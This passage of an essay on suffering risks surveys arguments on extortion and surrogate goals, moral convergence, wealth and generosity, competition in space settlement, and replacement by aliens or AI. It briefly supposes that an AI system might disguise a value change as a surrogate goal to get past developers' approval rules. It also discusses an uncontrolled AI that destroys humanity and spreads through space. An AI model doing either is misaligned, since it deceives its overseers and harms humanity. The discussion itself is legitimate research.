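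Few others have published on it. Moorhouse and MacAskill explain that learning about threats can make them more likely, so researchers are reluctant to spread their work widely. The field is also tiny. In *Summer Update 2026*, the Center on Long-Term Risk reports that "very limited capacity" is holding back its work on safe Pareto improvements. When it announced a course on the subject that year, it estimated the total effort in the area as equivalent to about two and a half full-time workers.

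### Whether resistance to extortion can wait

According to the 2017 comment, making our civilisation harder to extort was much less urgent than keeping control of the AI systems we build. A later civilisation would presumably understand threats far better than we do, and DiGiovanni agrees that advanced AI systems will probably adopt safe Pareto improvements without our help.

He is more worried that people or early AI systems will make the improvements impossible before anyone sees the need for them. For example, surrogate goals may work only if an agent adopts them before it makes any other bargaining commitments. An agent that already hates the platinum spheres cares about the threats it will face, so it won't inflate its demands. But an agent that sets its demands first, knowing that its successors will face only harmless threats, has less reason to restrain itself. Others may then refuse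 to deal with those successors on the same terms.

Sensible precautions could also prevent an AI system from adopting a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni imagines developers who forbid their system to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then killed every human, no one would be left to approve the change.

The 2017 author made an exception only for losing control of AI systems. DiGiovanni's example suggests that this exception should be wider, because the developers still had control when they imposed the rule but hadn't thought about surrogate goals. The 2017 suggestion to spread strong emotional commitments to resisting extortion carries a similar danger, because people who consider any dealings with a threatener shameful might also reject surrogate goals and fallback agreements.

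Nobody knows how likely such mistakes are. The case for acting early rests on conceptual arguments and some preliminary tests of AI models, most of them from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that exists to work on the problem. Its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* also mentions research on how its efforts might backfire, specifically on when promoting safe Pareto improvements could undermine them. This uncertainty is a reason to avoid irreversible commitments, including an early commitment to one defence.

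Keeping options open takes much less work than solving the problem, so most of the research could still wait, as the 2017 author thought. DiGiovanni suggests the developers in his example could let their system adopt a surrogate goal if it can't reach any humans. He thinks this would carry minimal risk, but an AI system that wanted to change its values for other reasons might try to disguise the change as a surrogate goal, so the developers would need to define the exception narrowly.

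## Whether concern for suffering grows with knowledge and wealth

A civilisation that can resist threats will use its power against suffering only if it still cares about suffering by then. Arguments about whether it will still care are based on how human values have changed so far and on what we might want if we knew more or were wealthier.

### The case for optimism

Brauner and Grosse-Holz compare our descendants' preferences with those we would have after long and careful thought. The two sets could be parallel, meaning our descendants want what we would want; orthogonal, meaning they care about things that leave us indifferent; or anti-parallel, meaning they value exactly what we would hate. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think the anti-parallel case is very unlikely, because very few of the vast number of possible preferences are the exact opposite of ours.

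They expect a good deal of overlap because our descendants should be better at moral reflection. Our descendants will probably be more intelligent and have more time, and they might have machines that let one being feel what another feels. Experiencing a day as a caged hen, for example, might change someone's view of keeping hens in cages.

Present human values also seem mostly benign to them, and they blame most of the suffering humans cause today on indifference or laziness. Societies have rules against hurting people but not against helping them, and most people would prefer all humans and animals to be happy if everything else stayed the same. Our descendants would therefore, they argue, deliberately create much more happiness than misery, and even slight concern for the minds our descendants used as tools might be enough to give those minds decent lives. They conclude that only people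 with fairly strong suffering-focused views should expect human expansion into space to be bad.

This is a good argument for expecting little deliberate cruelty (a small d in the suffering balance), but a weaker one for expecting little by-product suffering (b). Brauner and Grosse-Holz give an example of the problem themselves. Conservationists don't want wild animals to suffer, and people who want to help wild animals have nothing against ecosystems as such. Their preferences are orthogonal, yet conservationists would preserve a habitat that the other group would transform.

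### DiGiovanni's reply

DiGiovanni accepts that our descendants will probably be better informed than we are. He objects that people could make better decisions than we would and still make the future bad overall.

He also doubts that reflection would remove every bias. A species that thought life wasn't worth its suffering would leave few descendants, and cultures that discourage having children tend to disappear, so surviving civilisations will tend to favour spreading life. More reflection may not correct this bias, because everyone taking part would share it. Our descendants could refine our values and still fill many planets with beings, some of whom would have terrible lives.

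DiGiovanni also disagrees with Brauner and Grosse-Holz about ethics. They mostly treat happiness as able to cancel out suffering. This implies that a world where everyone is very happy can be worse than one where a huge population lives in agony, if the second world also has enough people whose lives are barely worth living. Philosophers call this the Very Repugnant Conclusion. Someone who rejects it may take little comfort from a prediction that happiness will exceed misery. But this ethical disagreement affects only how we judge the future, and gives no reason to expect more suffering in it.

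He adds that a good future may be harder to produce than a bad one. Many people who study the long-term future think that a very good one must combine many things, such as freedom, variety and knowledge, while intense pain can occur without any such combination. A civilisation that got most things right but missed a few could therefore create little value and a lot of suffering.

His predictions about powerless beings are also gloomier. Factory farming would have surprised anyone in 1921 who expected moral progress to reduce the suffering humans cause, and he thinks people could neglect artificial minds in the same way, since these are even stranger to us than animals. He finds it plausible that convenient alternatives will end factory farming, but helping wild animals would take a large coordinated effort that many environmentalists, and even many vegans, oppose. Small probabilities matter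 at this scale. A one-in-a-million chance that our descendants spread wildlife to a million planets like Earth adds, on average, one Earth's worth of wild animal suffering.

The two sides also disagree about how much more our descendants would devote to goals we would endorse than to opposite ones. To estimate how much existing suffering our descendants might relieve, Brauner and Grosse-Holz assumed they would devote 40 times as many resources to the goals we would endorse. DiGiovanni puts the ratio at 10 at most, because some well-meant help would increase populations and so increase extreme suffering. Lowering the ratio to 10 makes Brauner and Grosse-Holz's estimate imply that our descendants would cause more suffering than they relieve. Neither ratio comes from data, so this reversal is better evidence that the estimate depends heavily on the assumed ratio than that the future will be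 bad.

### Facts that both sides can use

*The Future Might Not Be So Great* (Anthis, 2022) surveys a wider range of arguments, including several that could support either optimism or pessimism. One example is factory farming. People don't want the suffering for its own sake, which is a reason for optimism, but they choose not to end it even though they could do so now.

Past moral progress is similarly ambiguous. Violence and oppression have declined, but this has mainly benefited humans, who may be a small minority of future beings that can suffer. Anthis also notes that people often had selfish reasons to behave better. For example, extending rights to more people can increase the supply of labour.

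A more useful question may be whether beings who can suffer will be able to protect themselves. A small simulated mind that belongs to someone else may be as helpless as a farmed hen, with nothing to offer and no way to leave. Anthis is more hopeful if useful machines don't need the capacity to suffer, because builders could then leave it out.

Anthis scored the arguments and combined the scores in several ways, using other people's estimates as well as his own. The total value of human expansion, counting both happiness and suffering, came out highly negative about 30% of the time, weakly negative 40% and weakly positive 30%. These percentages aren't probabilities, but show how the result varied with whose scores he used and how he combined them. He recommends strong scepticism about all such estimates.

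### Whether moral views converge

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that most people with power would eventually reach the correct moral view and want to act on it, even if nothing goes badly wrong in the meantime.

People already agree about a lot, but mainly about things that are useful for almost any purpose, such as health and wealth. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks we should satisfy people's desires will both support hospitals. Once everyone is healthy and rich, these two will want different things. The first might choose a life of uniform bliss with hardly any desires left, which the second might not value much.

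Some agreement also comes from pressure. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until 1890, when its president, under pressure from the US government, announced a revelation against it. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy, and may do so sincerely, but the change didn't start with better moral reasoning.

More reflection might even make people's views diverge. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare it to two people walking from the same spot in different directions, who are still close after ten metres but may be very far apart after a hundred miles. Superintelligent AI advisers could correct errors of fact and logic, but people might choose advisers who share their outlook, as politicians do now, or ignore advice they dislike.

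Moral progress so far may also have depended on luck or on economic conditions. If Germany had won the Second World War, modern values might be much more authoritarian, and people with those values would probably see that as progress. Liberal values may have spread because societies that hold them do better in an industrial economy. In that case, we can't count on the trend to continue once human labour has no economic value.

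Even a reliable process might not help everyone. Many groups won better treatment by protesting and striking, which some victims can't do. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that designers could create digital minds that never complain. We couldn't judge how such a mind was being treated from its lack of complaints.

Moorhouse and MacAskill expect trouble whether or not there are objective moral truths. If moral realists are right that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks, people might discover the truth and agree on it. But they think it would probably strike most people as very strange, so few would want to live by it. Some philosophers hold that nobody can sincerely believe something is wrong without feeling some motivation to avoid it. In that case, people may prefer not to learn what morality demands. Other philosophers think someone can believe something is wrong and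 not care, in which case everyone might know the truth and ignore it.

Anti-realists deny that there are objective moral truths. Moorhouse and MacAskill focus on the version that ties what is right to each person's preferences, perhaps as they would be after ideal reflection. On this view, people would find it easier to care about what is right by their own standards, but would have less reason to expect those standards to match other people's. Two people might both decide to maximise pleasure and still disagree about which experiences are best and what kinds of minds should have them. They might also disagree about what counts as ideal reflection, with no objective standard to settle it.

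### Avoiding suffering is an easier target

Moorhouse and MacAskill ask about a mostly great future, one that achieves most of the value it could. Avoiding vast suffering requires much less agreement, since two people who disagree about the best possible experience may still agree that nobody should be in agony. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a great future depends on ten independent moral questions, and people have a 50% chance of getting each one right. Their chance of getting all ten right is about one in a thousand. If avoiding vast suffering depends on only two of the questions, such as whether unfamiliar minds matter and whether sparing them pain is worth a small sacrifice, their chance of avoiding it is one in four.

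The arguments from anti-realism and from longer reflection are therefore much weaker, because people's values can diverge widely while they all still want to avoid suffering. Nearly everyone dislikes their own suffering, and most people dislike at least some suffering in others, so they start from fairly similar views. Under moral realism, the badness of suffering also seems a much less alien truth than the nature of the best possible future. But Anthis points out that we can't be sure what an objective morality would require. It might even require us to create suffering, and we might then refuse to follow it.

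Weak motivation is still a problem when the question is about concern for suffering, because people can agree that suffering is bad without giving up anything to prevent it. Some victims still can't speak for themselves, and past progress may still have depended on economic conditions that won't last.

Avoiding an s-risk is in one way harder than achieving a mostly great future. The future could still be mostly great if a civilisation wasted 1% of its resources, but using that 1% to run simulations full of pain could be an s-risk, however well everyone else lived. Even if most people cared about suffering, the rest could still cause it unless someone stopped them.

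### Whether wealth makes people more generous

Growing richer may make people more generous even if they don't become wiser. Each extra dollar someone spends on herself improves her life less than the one before, but the millionth dollar she gives to others may do almost as much good as the first. If so, Moorhouse and MacAskill explain, a very rich person with even a weak wish to do good should give away almost everything.

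To illustrate how strong this effect could be, suppose a person gets satisfaction of ln(c) from spending c dollars on herself and g/m from giving away g dollars, where m is fixed. Spending an extra dollar on herself adds 1/c to her satisfaction and giving it away adds 1/m, so she spends the first m dollars on herself and gives away the rest. If m is $1 million, she gives nothing when she has $500,000, half when she has $2 million, and 99.9% when she has $1 billion.

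Billionaires give away little relative to their wealth. Moorhouse and MacAskill put their total wealth at around $16 trillion. If it earned 5% a year after inflation, they could give away $800 billion a year without becoming any poorer, but they give around $50 billion, or about 6% of that income. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that richer people within rich countries may even give a smaller share than others.

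They consider this only weak evidence about a much richer future. Some billionaires may plan to give later, and for some, m may exceed their current wealth. But some selfish wants may have no limit. A person might want as many blissful copies of herself as possible, a larger monument than her rival's, or more galaxies for a collection. Many unselfish goals also have nothing to do with suffering, such as spending a fortune on shrines out of sincere devotion.

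A civilisation wouldn't have to give away most of its wealth to avoid causing suffering, though. Suppose a tenth of its economy relies on processes that involve suffering, and painless substitutes take 20% more resources. Replacing all those processes would take 2% of its output, a third of the 6% that billionaires give. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that even if most people didn't care about digital beings, the minority who did could bargain for better treatment of them, as long as it took few enough resources. So the argument from wealth is more convincing for preventing suffering than for reaching a near-best future, provided that some of the money goes to the beings who suffer, which we can't infer from billionaires' total giving.

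### What people say about animals and digital minds

Surveys can show whether people's concern is spreading to more kinds of beings, though not what a mature civilisation would value. RSPCA's *Kindness Index 2026 key findings* (2026) reports a YouGov poll of 5,619 UK adults in March 2026, in which more people than the year before recognised animals as sentient, for every species surveyed except dogs, which stayed at 94%. Yet 68% described themselves as meat eaters, up 6% since 2022. Brauner and Grosse-Holz mention that people seem to care much less about farm animals when researchers question them indirectly.

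Survey results about machines are harder to interpret. According to Verasight's *Seven in ten say animals, nature, or robots can experience feelings* (2026), 68% of 1,000 Americans agreed in May 2026 that "non-human entities (e.g., animals, nature, or robots)" experience feelings. Someone who thinks dogs have feelings but robots don't could agree, so the poll gives almost no evidence of how many people think robots have feelings.

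A better test is to ask people what they would owe an AI system that had experiences. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked 825 US adults and 582 AI researchers such questions in May 2024. Support for protecting these systems was far lower than support for protecting animals or the environment, and closer to support for protecting businesses. Both groups were divided over whether to protect the systems' welfare for their own sake. The questions assumed that the systems had experiences, so doubts about machine consciousness probably don't fully explain the low support, and some people may not think that being able to feel is enough to matter morally.

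Attitudes towards AI may be changing. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) reports that moral concern for AI rose between 2021 and 2023, when 38% of US adults supported legal rights for sentient AI. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) continues the series with a late-2024 survey of 1,099 US adults, in which 66% supported a ban on developing sentient AI, up from 58% in 2021. A ban would prevent AI systems from suffering, but people may support it mainly to protect themselves. Dreksler and colleagues found that 59% of the members of the public they surveyed thought AI systems with experiences would be more dangerous to humanity than systems without them.

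There is little sign that people who know more about AI care more about it. Dreksler and colleagues found no significant difference between AI researchers and the public on protecting AI welfare for its own sake, though knowing how to build an AI system is very different from understanding what might matter to it. Pauketat and colleagues compared a nationally representative group with 1,510 Americans recruited through Prolific, a website that finds people for studies. The Prolific group was better educated and more familiar with AI, but showed less moral concern for it. Knowledge probably wasn't the reason, because people who read and watched more about AI tended to show more concern, and demographic differences explained only about 4% of the gap.

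Experts are unsure how public opinion of digital minds will develop. For *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), 50 of 67 experts estimated what share of citizens will believe that digital minds should have basic protection from harm. The median answer was 50%, with a standard deviation of 24 percentage points. One reason they gave for expecting support was that people may become more willing to pay for AI welfare as they grow richer. Support from half of all citizens might be enough to pass a law in a democracy, but many people would still have little reason to obey it where nobody could check.

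### Telling wisdom from circumstance

People may treat others better because they understand more, or because good treatment has become cheaper or more profitable. Improvements of the second kind may not last into the far future, because they could reverse if good treatment became more expensive or less profitable.

Sacrifice is one sign of understanding. If a country banned cages while cage-free eggs were still much more expensive, that would suggest its people had come to care about hens. A ban passed after cell-grown meat and eggs had become cheaper would be much weaker evidence, although it would help the hens just as much. The sacrifice would be even stronger evidence if those it helped could neither offer anything in return nor cause trouble if they were refused.

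Agreement would also be better evidence if people reached it independently. Countries that trade with each other and watch the same films may agree only because ideas spread between them. If societies with different economies and little contact agreed, that would suggest that something about the arguments or about suffering itself had persuaded them. Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether aliens and AI systems would also come to agree with humans. We can't yet test this with aliens, and AI systems trained on human writing wouldn't be independent of us.

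Researchers could test the effect of reflection more directly by choosing people at random to spend several weeks discussing the treatment of animals, with good arguments and accurate information on each side. A few years later, they could compare what those people bought with what others bought at the same prices. A lasting change in behaviour would be better evidence than a change in survey answers, since British adults have become more likely to call animals sentient but also more likely to call themselves meat eaters.

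Free, healthy and educated people are more productive, which has given governments and employers a selfish reason to respect their rights. The hardest test of concern for suffering would come if machines did nearly all the work and that reason disappeared. If people still kept their rights, and extended similar protection to animals and digital minds, economic need could not be the explanation.

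## Whether competition removes concern for suffering

People who would make sacrifices to prevent suffering may have little say over the future if those sacrifices leave them with fewer resources than people who don't care about suffering. In a series of forum posts, *What values will control the Future?*, Buhler (2023) argues that we should expect this, other things being equal, when groups compete to settle space. He calls it the Upside-focused Colonist Curse, because the competition favours colonists who think only about the good things they can create.

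Suppose two groups are competing for the same territory. Both want to fill it with happy beings, but only one also minds suffering. That group expects some suffering if it settles the stars as fast as it can, so it slows down to look for safer methods and may leave some stars alone. The other group has no reason to hold back, so it ends up with more of the universe. Buhler uses the term "disvalue penalty" for the amount of bad, by its own standards, that an agent would have to cause to create as much good as it can. An agent with a larger penalty accepts more limits on how it expands.

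In this scenario, the civilisation as a whole becomes less concerned about suffering, even though no individual does, because those who care about it control a shrinking share of the resources.

Something similar could happen between countries before anyone leaves Earth. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers how competition during a period of explosive growth could favour the least conscientious countries. Those that protected the environment or gave digital beings legal rights might fall behind those that did not.

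### Selection within and between civilisations

*The Grabby Values Selection Thesis*, an earlier post in the series, distinguishes two processes. Within a civilisation, groups whose values favour expansion gain resources faster than their neighbours and gradually come to dominate. The post cites Robin Hanson's 1998 prediction that, if nobody has property rights in unclaimed stars, colonists at the front of an expanding wave will come to value mainly whatever keeps them there. Between civilisations, the more expansionist ones end up with more territory.

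Buhler thinks that competition within a civilisation, if it continued, would have a much stronger effect than competition between civilisations, because it offers more room for selection. A civilisation could contain millions of groups that compete for thousands of generations, but it might meet only a few other civilisations. An early lock-in of values would stop competition within the civilisation and leave only competition between civilisations.

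One commenter on the post thought both effects were weak. Strong selection requires many different agents to compete for a long time, with the winners gaining influence or making more copies of themselves. The people now trying to control advanced AI seemed to him only somewhat more power-hungry than average. Buhler replied that the race to settle space hasn't started, so we shouldn't expect to see its effects yet. That is reasonable, but it also means there is no direct evidence for his prediction, and he says he is very unsure how large the effect would be.

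### Expanding first and pursuing other aims later

The main objection comes from Carl Shulman, who argued in 2012 that patient agents with almost any values could settle space first and do what they wanted with it afterwards. He compared the Eudaimonians, a civilisation that wants to create rich and happy lives, with their neighbours the Locusts, who only want to expand. The Eudaimonians can send out self-copying probes as fast as the Locusts do, and put off creating happy lives until they have reached the most distant galaxies.

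Each probe would have to carry instructions for what to do at the end, but these might add only a billionth to the data it stores. Shulman suggested that they might slow the probe by a trillionth, which would leave the Eudaimonians a hundredth of a light year behind the Locusts after a race of ten billion light years. Because the expansion of the universe puts everything beyond a few billion light years out of reach, the race ends before such a small gap matters. If the supply of unclaimed stars were endless, the Locusts would eventually surround the Eudaimonians.

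Buhler answers that waiting works much less well for people who want to prevent suffering, because they also care about suffering during the race. If the fastest way to expand uses computations that suffer, they can't leave that problem until later. They also need to work out how to avoid a disastrous conflict before they meet a rival. They have more to fear from errors and sabotage, since a small fault in a program meant to create happy minds might create miserable ones. Many of the people who care most about suffering also doubt that anyone should settle space, so they might never join the race.

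A civilisation could do much of this preparation once, before the first launch, and copy it into every probe. Refusing to run computations that suffer could be a more lasting handicap. But Shulman pointed out in reply to a reader that probes need to be mostly fuel, propulsion and protection against collisions, which leaves less room for computation. The suffering during the race would then be small compared with what a careless winner might cause over the following billions of years. A civilisation that hates suffering would therefore have a strong reason to claim the stars first, even if it planned to leave them empty, unless it believed that causing suffering is wrong even to prevent far more.

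The objection fails if nobody can compete without causing a great deal of suffering. Another commenter on *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* compares full technological maturity to the summit of a mountain. If the only path to the top passes through experiments that cause suffering, those who refuse to take it will fall behind, but nobody knows whether there are other paths they could choose.

Within a single civilisation, people who care about suffering could also join a careless group and press it to take precautions. Buhler expects this to fail gradually, because the group will push out the people who press hardest, since they slow it down the most, and keep those who complain least.

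### Whether the handicap compounds

A small handicap can be trivial or fatal to a group, depending on whether it compounds and leaves the group further behind each year. Two calculations with invented numbers show the difference.

- **Slower travel.** Two civilisations expand in all directions from distant starting points, one at 99% of the other's speed. Volume grows with the cube of the radius, so in the same time the slower one reaches 0.99³, or 97%, of the volume its rival reaches. This is as true after a billion years as after a thousand.
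- **Slower growth.** Two groups begin with equal resources, but one grows 0.1 percentage points a year more slowly. After t years it has about e^(−0.001t) times as much as its rival. After 10,000 years that is one part in 22,000, which leaves it with under 0.01% of the total.

A delay before departure matters even less than slower travel if the rival is far away. Suppose one civilisation deliberates for a million years and then expands as fast as its rival. When the rival has been expanding for a billion years, the late starter will fill a volume 99.7% as large. But if the rival lives around the next star, the rival will have taken everything nearby long before the deliberation ends.

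Competition between civilisations therefore looks mostly like the first calculation. One commenter adds that, with good enough propulsion, every civilisation would expand at close to the speed of light, so even large differences in their desire to expand would hardly affect their speed.

Competition within a civilisation could look more like the second calculation, because groups can reinvest what they earn. In the earlier example, replacing every process that involved suffering took 2% of a society's output. If a careless rival grows by 5% a year, a careful society that reinvests the same share of its remaining output grows by about 4.9%, which gives the gap of 0.1 percentage points used in the second calculation.

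However, no society can grow by 5% a year for 10,000 years. At that rate, the careless society would become a trillion times richer in less than 570 years, when the careful one would still have 58% as much wealth as the careless one. Growth must slow greatly once both have used up nearby resources. To displace the careful society almost completely, the careless one would have to keep gaining at its expense after that, by conquering its territory, buying it or outnumbering its people. If defenders have the advantage in space, as Ćirković argued against Torres, or if the careful society refuses to sell, it might keep most of its share indefinitely.

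The damage also depends on how much the careful group owned at the start. Suppose careful people cause 0.001 units of by-product suffering per unit of resources and careless people cause 0.1. If each group starts with half the resources, the average is about 0.05, and eliminating the careful group only doubles it. If the careful group starts with 99%, the average is about 0.002 and eventually rises fiftyfold. The curse therefore does the most harm to a civilisation that starts out humane.

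A civilisation might have plenty of time to stop competition from removing its concern for suffering. If the 1% who don't care about suffering grow 0.1 percentage points a year faster than the other 99%, they need about 4,600 years to catch up. But Buhler thinks advanced AI could make selection within a civilisation especially fast and strong. If the gap were 10 points, catching up would take only about 46 years.

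Competition could also reduce the suffering that comes from threats. If those who hate suffering own very little, nobody gains much by threatening them, so T falls in the suffering balance even as b rises. Buhler accepts this for a future where the dominant agents are indifferent to suffering, but he points out that suffering from carelessness and error would remain. How much this matters depends on whether threats or by-products account for more of the risk, which is the subject of the earlier disagreement.

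### Whether competition rewards cooperation instead

Competition can favour fairness over ruthlessness. Vallstrom (2024), in *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, treats morality as a set of adaptations to problems of cooperation. Individuals who share fairly attract partners, while cheats lose them, so fairness can spread. The same pressure would act on AI systems if they met the conditions for evolution, which are roughly that they vary, copy themselves and differ in how successfully they do so.

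On this account, wealth and safety make cooperation more advantageous, because each further unit of resources does its owner less good. This could also explain why we see no sign of other civilisations in such a large and old universe (the Fermi paradox). Advanced societies may have enough and see little point in settling whole galaxies. If so, both R and the risk stay small.

Diminishing returns give rich agents a reason to avoid petty theft, but much less reason to avoid conquest. Suppose an agent's satisfaction rises by 1 each time its resources double, and falls by 0.01 if it cheats and its partners desert it. An agent with 1,000 units gains 1 by stealing another 1,000, which far exceeds the loss. An agent with a million units gains only 0.0014 from the same theft, so it stays honest. But it would still gain 1 by stealing another million.

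They also have to apply to nearly every civilisation. If 99 in 100 are content with one star system and the other wants as many as it can get, that one will settle the galaxy.

Vallstrom cites experiments with two bargaining games. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. In the dictator game, the second player must take whatever the first one gives. In the ultimatum game, the second player often rejects unfair offers despite losing money by doing so, which gives the first player a selfish reason to be fair.

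The main experiment Vallstrom cites tested whether this still happens when the sums are large. Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues (2011), in *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games*, note that earlier studies had found little change as the stakes rose. Yet many people who would turn down 1% of $10 would surely hesitate to turn down 1% of $10 million. Their experiment used much larger sums and a design that produced many low offers. As the stakes rose, people became less likely to reject the same percentage, and rejection rates approached zero. Vallstrom also cites findings that proposers offer a smaller share when there is more to divide.

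These results partly support him. People seem to insist more on fairness when the sum is small relative to what they have, so growing richer might make them fairer in dividing any given sum. But civilisations would be dividing stars and galaxies, and the experiments suggest that fairness weakens when the prize is very large. The players were also humans making a single decision about money, and an AI system or an alien might not feel the resentment that makes humans reject a low offer.

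A more serious limitation is that a player in the ultimatum game can refuse an offer, unlike a farmed hen or a simulated mind. The dictator game is a closer comparison because the other player is powerless, and people often give something anyway, but the recipient is still human. Evolution could make powerful agents fair to one another without giving them a reason to care about those who can't bargain. A meat company, for example, can honour every contract with its customers while keeping its animals in terrible conditions.

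### Coordination as a remedy

If competition does favour those who don't care about suffering, the most direct remedy is to change what it rewards. Nick Bostrom proposed this in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), though he was considering a wider danger. He thought unchecked competition might lead to the "gradual elimination of all forms of being that we care about", even as life became more complex and intelligent.

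In one of his scenarios, digital minds hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised programs, until the economy flourishes but nobody in it is conscious. In another, conscious beings survive but give up play, art and friendship because these don't help them compete. The first would be a catastrophe for almost anyone who values happiness, but it wouldn't be an s-risk because it would contain no suffering. The second might be an s-risk if the beings were miserable and there were enough of them.

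Bostrom argued that under some conditions the only remedy would be a globally coordinated policy that made it profitable to keep what we value. Such a policy might not have to take much from anyone. If avoiding suffering used up 2% of a society's output, for example, a 2% tax on those who didn't avoid it would remove their advantage. But the tax would have to cover everyone and last as long as the competition did.

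A singleton could enforce such a policy. Bostrom (2006) uses the term for a world with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or an AI system. *What is a singleton?* argues that a good singleton could solve coordination problems that many independent powers might be unable to solve, but that a singleton could also be bad or neutral. A bad one might lock in its values. Even a good one would end competition only within its own territory and might fall behind a more expansionist civilisation elsewhere.

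It may be possible to protect good values without a single authority. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) mathematically models an economy of AI agents, each with a "constitution" that guides how it trades and expands, to find which constitutions would keep the agents taking care of humans under natural selection. Simple altruism isn't stable in the model, because selfish agents can invade. Having altruists enforce altruism isn't enough either, because agents that leave the enforcement to others can do better. If agents must also enforce enforcement, but only up to a fixed number of levels, the same problem remains at the highest level. Altruism becomes stable when the rule is recursive, so that agents enforce it against anyone who fails to enforce it, at every level.

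In simulations that began with identical agents and let their constitutions drift, both the recursive rule and the simpler rule with one level of enforcement kept the agents caring for humans longer. These results only partly confirmed the theory, and they come from a highly simplified economy. The same mechanism could protect a bad rule, since agents that punish every departure from a custom will preserve a cruel custom just as well. The mechanism would help reduce s-risk only if most agents already wanted to protect beings who can suffer, including those with nothing to trade.

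## What would happen otherwise, and whether the question can wait

If a civilisation doesn't expand into space, either another civilisation will use the resources there or nobody will. The effect of its expansion on suffering is therefore the net suffering it causes minus the net suffering that would have resulted from any other use of those resources. For example, a civilisation that causes 50 units of suffering increases the total by 50 if space would otherwise stay empty, but reduces it by 50 if it keeps out a neighbour that would have caused 100.

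### Who might replace us

Brauner and Grosse-Holz consider three possible replacements for humanity. Another species on Earth could develop technology in the hundreds of millions of years that life here has left. Aliens could settle the stars that we would have settled. An AI system that escaped human control could destroy humanity and spread through space. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect all three to be worse than our own descendants, because what we would value after careful thought probably depends partly on human culture and brains.

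The chance that someone else would settle space if humans didn't matters most to pessimists. A pessimist, who expects human settlement to be bad, should expect settlement by anyone else to be worse, so the chance of a replacement always makes human survival look better. For an optimist, who expects human settlement to be good, it makes survival more important if the replacement would be bad, but less important if the replacement would merely be less good.

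The argument needn't change Ana's mind about survival, though. Suppose she values human settlement at −10 and alien settlement at −20. If aliens have a 60% chance of taking our place, the average value of extinction is −12, so survival is better. If the chance is 40%, the average is −8, so survival is worse. DiGiovanni's reply to Brauner and Grosse-Holz gives the general condition that survival reduces suffering only if replacements would be more than 1/p times as bad as humanity, where p is the probability that humanity would be replaced.

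He thinks even this comparison is slightly too favourable to survival. Another species on Earth would probably need millions of years to catch up with our technology, and aliens might need billions, so they couldn't settle as large a region as we could. Suppose latecomers have a 50% chance of arriving and can reach 80% as much space. For our survival to reduce expected suffering, they would then have to be more than 2.5 times as bad as us per unit of space, instead of twice as bad.

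Nobody has good evidence about whether aliens who settled space would cause more or less suffering than humans would, because we know of only one species that might settle space. DiGiovanni notes that humans have extended moral concern beyond their own tribes and partly to animals. But humans have also committed genocide and built factory farms, and they are more prone to planned aggression than other primates. If concern for suffering comes from cooperation and careful reasoning, aliens might evolve about as much of it as we have. A species with goals unrelated to ours might create fewer minds of the kinds we care about, and so fewer miserable ones.

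Maxime Riché's *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* (2025) quotes an exchange on the same point. Tomasik thought a species that replaced us might be kinder if it resembled bonobos and crueller if it resembled chimpanzees, but would probably be less compassionate on balance, since humans value compassion unusually highly. Simon Knutsson suggested to him that any species able to settle space would have to cooperate well, and so might be more peaceful than we are. Tomasik replied that it might keep the peace through authoritarian rule, or through loyalty that stopped at its own members. Such a species could be peaceful internally and still treat other minds terribly.

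An uncontrolled AI is a special case because it would already be here. It would probably start settling space at once, so p is close to 1 and the question is whether it would cause more suffering than humans would. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think settlement guided by human values is better on nearly every moral view, because an AI with arbitrary goals might create huge numbers of digital minds as tools and not care how they felt. DiGiovanni very tentatively expects such an AI to cause slightly less suffering than humans would. Tomasik thinks some of these AIs would be worse than a humane AI and others better, especially those whose only goal is to minimise something. An AI whose goal was to minimise cancer, for example, would have no reason to fill planets with animals.

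### Tomasik's estimate

Tomasik estimates a 70% chance that colonising space would increase suffering, which leaves about a 30% chance that he would welcome it. He gave the same figures in an early forum essay, and in March 2013 he added a note to it saying he had become more worried that people who work to prevent extinction were causing astronomical suffering on balance. However, the figures are unchanged in the July 2019 version of *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*.

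Part of his uncertainty is about aliens. Even if humans are more compassionate than most aliens, human simulations would probably contain minds more like ours, which are more likely to suffer in ways we recognise. Adding another civilisation to the competition for space could also lead to dangerous conflicts.

Tomasik gives an example in which settlement by aliens has a value of −1 and settlement guided by human values has a value of −0.5. It is then better for humans to settle first if the chance that aliens would otherwise come is above 50%. But if there is a 50% chance that evolution or a rogue AI replaces human values with something as bad as the aliens, human settlement is worth −0.75 on average, and the threshold rises to 75%. He finds it hard to be that confident that aliens would come.

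The threshold also depends on how bad a rogue AI would be, assuming aliens are as likely to lose control of theirs as we are. Under Tomasik's formula, the threshold would be 50% if a rogue AI caused no suffering, and about 95% if it were ten times as bad as the aliens themselves. In the second case, nearly all the suffering would come from AI systems that either civilisation might release, so human compassion would make little difference, and going first would help only if the aliens were almost certain to come.

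Better control makes compassion matter more. In the simpler example, if the chance of losing control fell from 50% to 10%, human settlement would be worth −0.55 and the threshold would fall to 55%. Someone who believes humans are kinder than aliens therefore has a strong reason to work to keep kind people, or systems that share their values, in charge.

### Treating humanity as typical

Riché's posts belong to a series called *Evaluating the Existence Neutrality Hypothesis*, which starts by assuming that humanity's descendants would be fairly typical of civilisations that settle space. The series concerns the claims that other civilisations would eventually take most of the resources our descendants would have used, and that they would do about as much good with each unit of resources as our descendants would. If both claims are true, humanity's survival matters much less than what it does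 if it survives.

In *Updating the importance of reducing the chance of a misaligned AI becoming space-faring upwards*, Riché estimates that if humanity never settled space, other civilisations would recover 84% of our resources and use them 90% as well. Together, these estimates imply that those civilisations would create about 75% of the value our descendants would have created there, so preventing extinction is worth about 75% less than it would be if nobody replaced us.

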